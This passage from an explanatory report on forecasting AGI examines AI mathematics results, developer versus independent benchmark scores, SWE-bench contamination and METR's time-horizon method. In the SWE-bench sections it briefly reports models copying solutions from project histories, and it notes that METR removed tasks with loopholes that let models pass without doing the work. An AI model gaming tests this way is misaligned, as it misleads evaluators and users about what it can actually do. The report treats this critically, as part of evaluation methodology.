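The discount should be nearly total if the developer decided what counted as success after seeing the results, or made so many attempts that several would be expected to succeed by luck alone. In the running example, 150 attempts would produce about three lucky successes even if AGI were far off. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.05, so a 10% forecast should rise by less than half a percentage point.

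## What counting the failures showed in mathematics

Forecasters usually have to guess how many attempts lie behind an announced success, but in mathematics they can sometimes look the number up. Since January 2026, several groups have given AI models a known set of problems and reported both failures and successes. AI companies announced their most famous proofs in the same months, so forecasters can compare those announcements with the groups' results.

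Much of this evidence concerns problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a mathematician who left many hundreds of open questions. Some are central to whole fields, and others attracted almost no attention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website. When Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* appeared in September 2026, the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

### Literature finds and the first counts

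In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers that solved them. He had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Finding forgotten proofs is useful, but a good search tool might do it even if AGI is far off, so these finds were much weaker evidence that AGI is near than new proofs would have been.

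New proofs followed within three months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives 4 January 2026 as the date of the first autonomous solution that Terence Tao confirmed. Later that month, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, in number theory. Tao thought earlier proofs might have influenced the model's answer but found its argument "rather different" from them.

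On 17 January, Tao (2026) warned that such successes gave a skewed picture. People who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little incentive to report it, he wrote, and their reports are less likely to spread. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for keeping a public record of attempts that included the failures. Based on that record, the true success rate on Erdős problems was only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions, but Tao noted that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easiest problems. He did not think AI tools could solve the median Erdős problem yet.

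Tsoukalas and colleagues counted more systematically, by running an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that contributors to an open-source library had by then written in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agent resolved nine of them, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

Counting solved statements can also overstate how many problems were solved. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that some of the 353 statements were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Whether it had resolved a fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two remained open.

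### Sixty-eight problems fixed in advance

At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most evidence of AI's research ability had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom list four shortcomings that Tao identified in announced results, and add a fifth:

- Reporting bias: people announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
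- Costs: developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- Human scaffolding: mathematicians may have guided the model, and without the prompts nobody can tell how much.
- Contamination: part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.
- Comparison across models: developers don't test different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which model could first have solved them. This is the one that Adamczewski and Bloom added.

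They designed their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to avoid all five. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems, looking for the most interesting and difficult. He required that a solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Because the problems were all open in August 2026, no current model could have memorised a complete solution.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help or internet access, but it can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must write a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A separate program checks that the proof is valid, concerns exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions.

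Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. It disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

Two successes out of 68 is a rate of about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%. A score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so these scores alone are only weak evidence that Astra was better than the others.

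Counting the original run, Astra resolved problem 74 in all six of its completed attempts and problem 126 in all four, so its original success was not simply luck. The other four models made a total of eight attempts at these two problems and failed every time. If each attempt had had an even chance of success, the probability of eight failures would have been 1 in 256. Astra could evidently do something that the earlier models could not, at least within this budget.

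OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software applied the $300 budget using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded Astra's disproof of problem 1, a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The disproof cost $405 and would have raised the score to 3 of 68. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a display that overstated how much of the $300 it had left.

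Additional attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, brought the number of conjectures proved or disproved to five. Besides the first two, Astra disproved problem 1 in two of four attempts and proved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. All 172 of its completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. If those attempts were independent, their average chance of success was probably below 2%.

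A list of successes can be misleading about cost. The cheapest successful attempt at each of the five conjectures cost between $47 and $617, and these five attempts together cost about $1,600. Someone who published only those attempts, with their true costs, could say that AI had solved five important problems for $1,600. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, nearly 140 times as much. The original run cost much less per solution, at roughly $20,000 for two.

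### What the 3% leaves out

The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians might accept as a final result on the conjecture.

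Bloom's choices were subjective, as he and Adamczewski acknowledge. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single new idea might conceivably solve all seven. If so, the problems are not fully independent and the interval of 1% to 10% is somewhat too narrow. The interval also applies to problems like these, not to the rest of mathematics.

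The list itself has another selection effect. People had been trying AI models on Erdős problems for more than a year, and Bloom could choose only from those still unsolved. By his rough estimate, AI had already solved three to five problems of this calibre, including the unit distance conjecture. These would have been natural choices if they had still been open. The older models therefore scored zero partly because of how the list was made, as with benchmarks built from questions that earlier models had failed.

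The list was also useful because it was public before the next round of announcements, so neither OpenAI nor anyone else could choose the 68 problems after seeing which ones AI had solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so 25% is not a score for any model.

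More attempts with the same model probably would not have produced this rise. Astra's 172 failures suggest it had little chance on most of the remaining problems. OpenAI's October results came from an internal model, and a better model or much more computing per problem is a more likely explanation than luck.

### First Proof

First Proof instead uses problems that arose in its contributors' own research and that they have solved but not published. The contributors' proofs are fairly short. Expert referees grade the answers, so a model doesn't have to write in Lean.

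In the first batch, in February 2026, anyone could spend a week attempting ten problems. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The conditions were loosely controlled. OpenAI said that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and that people had selected some answers as the best of a few attempts. It admitted that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

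The organisers ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) published the problems, the AI systems' answers and the referees' reports. Thirty referees assessed 39 submissions from four systems without knowing which system wrote each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven problems basically right.

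The organisers tested five systems on the third batch in October. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) specifies a single try at each question with no further interaction. Each system had 24 hours for the test. Wrong answers now lost points, so a system could score higher by leaving a question blank. The results were much better (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, software from an academic team that combines several companies' models, solved nine of ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

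ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second. The improvement could partly be luck or easier questions, because the problems were new each time and nine successes in ten problems are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Costs fell more clearly, from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model and from $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

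ProofCouncil's score of nine is also a best-of-*N* result, the highest of five, but the selection is harmless here because First Proof published all five systems' results. A reader who wants to know how a single query to the leading model performs can use that score, which was seven.

Astra solved 70% of one set of research problems in October, after a pre-release version had solved 3% of another set in September. Both figures can be right because the problems differed. A mathematician had already solved each of First Proof's problems in at most 12 pages, whereas many of Bloom's remained unsolved after decades of work and some may have no short solution. A forecaster who quotes only one of these percentages will give a very poor idea of what the model could do.

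### The announcements of 2026

The companies' own announcements contained less information. In May OpenAI announced the unit distance result. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, which it called "a selection" in text that Human Progress reposted. The company put the total cost at $2,000, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour on social media that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get these ten results, which would be a success rate of 2%.

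That is hearsay, and a forecaster shouldn't rely on it. But if it is true, and each failure cost as much as each success, about $200, the whole effort would have cost $100,000, or $10,000 per result. Adamczewski and Bloom found about the same cost per solution in their benchmark run, so the rumour is at least plausible.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof, also checked in Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. In this case OpenAI disclosed roughly what it had attempted. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and that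 the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours. The project used millions of dollars of computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

However, OpenAI started on these problems after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related questions with Alpöge for almost a year, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Willison quotes him as saying that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer when he asked again whether it had been trained on their sessions. Even a rumour that a problem can be solved helps a company decide where to spend its computing budget. These circumstances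 do not make the proof less correct, but they make it weaker evidence that the system could have succeeded without benefiting from other people's work.

The release of 6 October was the most informative because OpenAI said how many problems its internal model had attempted. Of about 4,000 problems, it published results on 372, or 9%, in 722 papers. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), about 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted, and another 27% covered special cases. OpenAI also supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the problems attempted.

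These proportions can't be compared directly with the 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and nobody outside the company knows how hard the typical one was. But the problems were not all easy, since the results covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

Errors seem to have been rare. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. If those three were the only failures presented as successes, OpenAI misreported fewer than one in a thousand of its failed attempts. Further checking may find more, but a forecaster can already assume a far lower rate of false successes here than for a promotional video.

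OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost the same, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The prompts are public for only ten results, so it is still unclear how much human guidance was behind most of the results.

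One of the October results was a partial answer to the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros still in question lie on one line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie beyond a certain distance from that line, which excluded a quarter of the region where mathematicians had not ruled them out. This result took more than the standard procedure, and OpenAI did not include it in the three-hour description. Later in October, the company proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

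On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, published a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in a post arguing that an ordinary paid subscription would not have been enough for the proof, pointed out that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing he had used.

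The missing attempt count matters little here, since a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis could hardly be luck. It is also hard to argue that Anthropic chose the target afterwards. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky says that one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

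How to divide the credit for the proof remains uncertain. Alpöge is an expert, and the proof was a collaboration, so it is better evidence of what a leading mathematician can do with an AI system and a large budget than of what the system can do alone. The benchmark runs are more useful for judging unaided ability, because nobody helped the models.

### Updating on a count

The counts support the sceptics on several points. The October 2025 claims were wrong, published successes made solutions look much cheaper than they were, and most attempts at important open problems failed even in autumn 2026. Someone who read only OpenAI's ten results in August might have expected Astra to do far better than 2 out of 68.

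But a forecaster who concluded in January that AI wouldn't contribute much to serious mathematics any time soon would have been badly surprised by November. The success rate of 1 or 2% was a fair description of the models of the time, but it gave no indication of how fast the rate would grow, so treating it as a lasting limit required an additional assumption.

The percentages also understated progress. The success rate rose only from 1 or 2% in January to 3% in September, but the January successes were mostly on easy problems, and Bloom had tried to keep easy problems off his list. When the problems get harder at the same pace as the models improve, the success rate stays flat. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by tracking a fixed set of problems, such as the 68, or by asking how much mathematicians had cared about the problems before AI solved them.

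The proof surprised forecasters as well as sceptics. Yudkowsky says that a week earlier, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035. By then OpenAI had published its partial result and the number of problems it had tried, so undisclosed failures were no longer a good reason to expect slow progress. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how soon a model that could solve 6% of a long list of problems would solve a much harder one, at least with an expert's help.

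How much this should move an AGI forecast depends on how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should generalise to anything that can be definitively tested, including much of AI research. That is plausible, but even within mathematics the models are weaker at the parts that software can't check. Referees in First Proof's third batch judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for writing quality. Citations had improved substantially since the previous batch. The citation and writing scores from First Proof's next test, in January 2027, may be more useful to an AGI forecaster than another rise in the number of correct proofs.

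## Whether outside testers reproduce developers' scores

A computer can check a mathematical proof regardless of who found it, but most other AI results are scores that depend on how the test was run. Independent evaluation, in which someone other than the developer designs and runs the test, is the obvious safeguard, but it isn't yet routine. Only eight of the 40 technical reports on open-weight models reviewed in *The novelty exposed* (2026) include any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two take some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, which may have used different test conditions.

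It is even rarer for two parties to report scores for the same model on the same test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and that party was often an outside leaderboard. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of results on tests of AI agents, compared with 0.8% on safety tests.

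### What an outside test controls

An evaluator can choose the tasks before seeing any scores, give every model the same tools and amount of computing power, apply one scoring rule, and publish every result. FrontierMath Erdős worked this way. But the developer still decides what to train on and which model to hand over. If the questions have leaked or the answer key is wrong, an outside tester will reproduce the error.

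This limits how much a forecaster can learn from a confirmed result. In the earlier example, a developer made one attempt and had a 10% chance of passing off a failure as a success, which cut the likelihood ratio from 10 to 2.4. Suppose an outside tester confirms every real success and lets through one false success in ten. The ratio then rises to about 7, and a confirmed result raises a 10% forecast to 44% instead of 21%. But if the false successes come from leaked answers, the tester will confirm all of them and the ratio will stay at 2.4.

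### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI said the model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported that the released model had scored about 10% in its own tests (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points, which is about four standard errors on tests of this size. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better set-up, more computing or different problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 to 290 problems between the two tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, had also tested o3 before its release. According to a news report republished by BusinessGhana, the foundation said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned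 for chat, and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee likewise said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI's 25%, like its 32% for o3-mini, may therefore have been a true score for a system that nobody could buy. If so, an AGI forecaster who relied on the 25% would have been wrong mainly about cost and timing.

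OpenAI had also paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the benchmark's core. Epoch admitted that it had not communicated the relationship clearly enough. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and that only a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. Epoch withheld some problems so that it could still test independently.

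Epoch published a score less than half of what OpenAI, its funder, had reported, which is some evidence of Epoch's independence.

### Comparisons beyond the famous cases

Reporters wrote about o3 because the gap between the developer's score and the outside testers' score was large. They have little reason to write about a score that outsiders reproduce, so a collection of well-known discrepancies will exaggerate how much developers overstate their scores. A fairer estimate needs comparisons chosen without looking at the gaps.

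Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. For each major developer, it used the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. The table below starts with the two best-documented large gaps, then lists seven of these models. It also includes one newer model, MiMo-V2-Flash, which the testing company Artificial Analysis tested.

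| Model | Test | Developer's score | Outside score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 57.6% | 33% | 24.6 |
| o3 | FrontierMath | 25% | about 10% | about 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
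| Grok 4 | GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | GPQA Diamond | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | GPQA Diamond | 83.7% | 83.5% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |

None of Epoch's gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer. (Epoch's list had an eighth model, Mistral Large, but Mistral had published no score of its own.)

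That conclusion is slightly too generous. The developer's score is higher for six of the seven models, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and the average gap is 1.1 points. Epoch's margins of error, 2 to 3 points per model, mostly reflect the small number of questions. But Epoch and the developers used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores, and the uncertainty about each gap is probably smaller than those margins. A real gap of about a point is plausible, though it would hardly matter to a forecast.

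A larger project, described in *How We Built This*, also found a small average gap. Its researchers took scores from three databases and compared developers' and outsiders' results for the same model on the same benchmark. In data up to March 2026, developers' scores were about 0.2 points too high on average. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matched scores to use. The researchers also excluded extreme gaps as probable data-entry errors, which could have removed a few real exaggerations.

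An average near zero can hide large differences between individual scores. Reuel and colleagues looked at 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, and found that the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. They did not adjust for chance, and a difference can favour either side. Developers' claims are still a fairly good guide to which models are stronger. Across 49 coding models, LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* reports a correlation of 0.79 between developers' own scores and a combination of verified benchmarks, community results and user votes.

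Some of the close agreement may also come from testers who kept adjusting their set-ups until their scores matched the developers'. Epoch AI says that people who test open models through outside hosting services have to experiment a lot, trying to reproduce known scores before they can trust their own set-ups. A tester whose score comes out ten points low will look for a bug, but will probably stop looking once the score matches the developer's.

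### Settings and selection

Much of the variation in AI agents' test scores comes from how the tests are set up. A scaffold is the software that runs the model, giving it instructions and tools and returning the results of each action. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, varying the prompt and the randomness of a model's answers on GPQA Diamond produced scores between 74% and 80%, a range that chance could explain.

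The largest gap in the table also involves a scaffold. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch, Brand and Denain (2025) compared their score of 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with the 57.6% that DeepSeek obtained using the Agentless scaffold. They noticed that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's set-up, which counted as a failed attempt. In February 2026 Epoch overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits and retested the main models, and their scores rose significantly (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). At least some of the earlier shortfall therefore came from Epoch's testing set-up.

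How a model is hosted can affect its score just as much. Outsiders often reach open models through companies that run them on their own servers, and some of these companies return errors or cut answers short. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its own model's score on a customer-service test differed by 23 points depending on which programming interface the tester used. Epoch AI found that hosts had more trouble with a new model than with an established one. Evaluators want to publish soon after a release, when these faults are most common, so the first outside score for a model may be too low.

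Some choices that look like cherry-picking are harmless. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because the others would not run reliably on its systems. Even if a model would have failed all 23 missing problems, a reported score of 75% would be 71.6% on the full set. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons. When it checked the effect using another group's results for GPT-5 Mini, the score changed by 0.1 points.

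Settings and selection are harder to separate when a developer tries several scaffolds and reports the best. Some scaffolds also generate several solutions and submit the one that looks most promising. A forecaster can accept the higher score if others could use the same set-up at a reasonable price, because the system as a whole can do the work. But if the developer chose the scaffold because it scored highest on the test itself, the score is partly due to luck, and the correction for the best of *N* variants applies.

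A reader could tell these cases apart from a full description of the settings, but developers seldom publish one. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, and the outsiders gave only 16.6% of them on average. In September, Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that, by published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie doubted this because the companies had said so little about how they got their numbers.

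### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Using the developer's exact settings would not help an outsider detect contamination, because contamination happens during training. It can undermine a benchmark that many independent groups use, as the case of SWE-bench Verified shows.

Each problem comes from a real bug in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Software then checks the fix with tests the model has not seen. The project's maintainers might still reject code that passes. METR (2026) asked maintainers whether they would accept such code.

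The tests are hidden from the model only during the evaluation. The original repairs are online, in projects that developers commonly train models on. Nearly half the problems come from one project, Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. In June 2025, Brand and Denain rated the contamination risk as high but thought the problems were mostly sound, with an error rate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In one of these, a correct solution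 failed unless it contained a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report did not mention. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not specify.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate. OpenAI said these 82 were extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or human to pass. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%.

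By September 2026 outside testers had recorded much higher scores. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, both with the same simple scaffold. If Vals AI ran all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty. Better models may infer some unstated requirements from the surrounding code. Another likely explanation is that the models memorized the original repairs, which independent testing does not rule out.

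OpenAI found direct evidence of such memory. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to draw out anything they remembered. All three reproduced details of some original repairs or problem descriptions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the setting that the hidden tests required.

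Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The record had risen by 6 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination could account for the whole rise. It probably doesn't, because the earlier record-holders may have memorised some solutions too. Even so, a forecaster could learn almost nothing from those six months of records.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed 200 broken tasks of the 731 in the public set, while human engineers counted 249. Most faults made correct answers fail, but some tests were so loose that incomplete fixes passed. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped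 the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. Epoch prevents this kind of copying on SWE-bench Verified by removing the later history from its copies of the projects and blocking internet access, but models can still recall solutions from training.

A hidden test set, made up of questions the evaluator has never published, is better protection. The evaluator can also compare a model's scores on public and hidden questions of similar difficulty. Epoch did this with FrontierMath's held-back problems and found no significant advantage for the OpenAI model it tested. However, outsiders can't inspect hidden questions for errors.

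Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, suggests that every leaderboard should have an audit trail with the results of error checks, any unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. The second score would be especially useful to forecasters, who could see how much of a rise in scores remained without the doubtful problems.

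### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time-horizon measurements come from an outside evaluator that chooses its own tasks, and AGI forecasters rely on them more than on any single benchmark. METR calculates a horizon in several steps:

1. It assembles tasks, mainly in software and machine-learning engineering. There are about 230 in around 80 families of related tasks, according to 4o4-ai.
2. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled human.
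3. It runs each AI model on each task, typically eight times, and scores every run as a pass or a fail.
4. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.
5. It plots these lengths against the models' release dates to find how fast they are growing.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one in Epoch's index:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(*h*/*t*))

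Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of five hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 65% of tasks that take a human two and a half hours and 35% of those that take ten. Its 80% horizon would be about one hour.

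At the start of 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, as a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or can replace a worker for that long.

In January, METR (2026) revised the measurements. It added tasks, changed or removed others, and switched to testing software developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. The revised doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months.

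METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that even the larger task set was nearly too easy by February. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a five-hour horizon grows to about 35 hours in a year, and METR would need many tasks about that long to measure it well. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model passes 80% of them. Its 50% horizon would be about 40 hours if β is 0.6 and about 27 hours if β is 0.8.

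In March, METR (2026) reported one such problem, a mistake in its use of regularisation, which is a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress at the revised rate. If the newest model's horizon fell by the full 20% and the oldest model's didn't change, the doubling time since 2023 would lengthen only from 4.3 to about 4.5 months.

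The choice of tasks leaves more room for error than the curve does. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail, so its method suits work with a definite right answer. It leaves out most work that depends on taste, negotiation, or other people's changing wishes, and nearly everything outside software and machine learning. Removing confusing tasks makes the measurements more reliable, but the remaining tasks are clearer than much ordinary work. SWE-bench Verified had the same bias because its reviewers kept only bugs with a clear description and a well-defined solution.

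### How evaluators choose what to test

Independent evaluators also introduce selection effects. METR measures public models but, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, may skip a release or publish late because its capacity is limited. If evaluators prioritize models that look important, weak releases will be missing from the record. This would have little effect on a trend drawn through the best models but would distort an estimate of typical progress.

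Choosing which models to retest by their claimed scores can also make honest developers look dishonest. Suppose ten equally good models each have a reported score with a chance error of 1.8 points, and a tester checks only the highest. The tester's score will be about 2.8 points lower on average, even though nobody exaggerated.

Developers decide who may test a model before its release, and a favourable early result can serve as publicity. An evaluator might hesitate to publish harsh findings for fear of losing access. METR's work inside Anthropic required much deeper access than a public benchmark does, so Anthropic had more control over what outsiders could learn.

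Interested parties other than developers can also fund tests. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many hosts, paid for Epoch's tests on its platform. Epoch disclosed this, said it had kept full editorial control, and reported several problems it had accessing models through OpenRouter.

All these evaluators also prefer tasks that software can score, because human graders are slow and expensive. So even a test that is run honestly and well, with no leaked answers, tends to focus on the skills in which AI improves fastest.

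### What outside testing does to the trend

Outside testers reproduce most of the scores developers report on simple question-and-answer tests, with results at most about a point lower. On agentic tests, the first outside score can be 10 to 25 points lower, but the gap shrinks when the tester improves the set-up. A forecaster who has both scores can treat them as a range. The developer's score usually better shows what a model can do with a well-chosen set-up, while the outside score is better for comparing models.

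A developer's advantage over outside testers changes the trend in scores only if it grows. On SWE-bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If better scaffolds had added 15 points to developers' scores in that time, as much as the largest scaffold effect Epoch found for Kimi K2 Thinking, they would explain about a quarter of the rise. Better scaffolds are also a form of progress, since they help customers as well as raise test scores.

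METR's measurements and Epoch's own tests make it unlikely that the rapid rise in coding and mathematics scores comes from how developers report their results. Contamination and narrow task selection are harder to rule out because they can affect outsiders' scores as well as developers'.

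## Whether test gains appear in real work

A model can score well on a fair test and still be of little use at work, where a client or colleague may leave requirements unstated and reject work that is technically correct. Field measurements, which record what AI does in real work, are a second check on benchmark scores. They also have selection effects, some of which make AI look less useful than it is.

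### METR's trials with working developers

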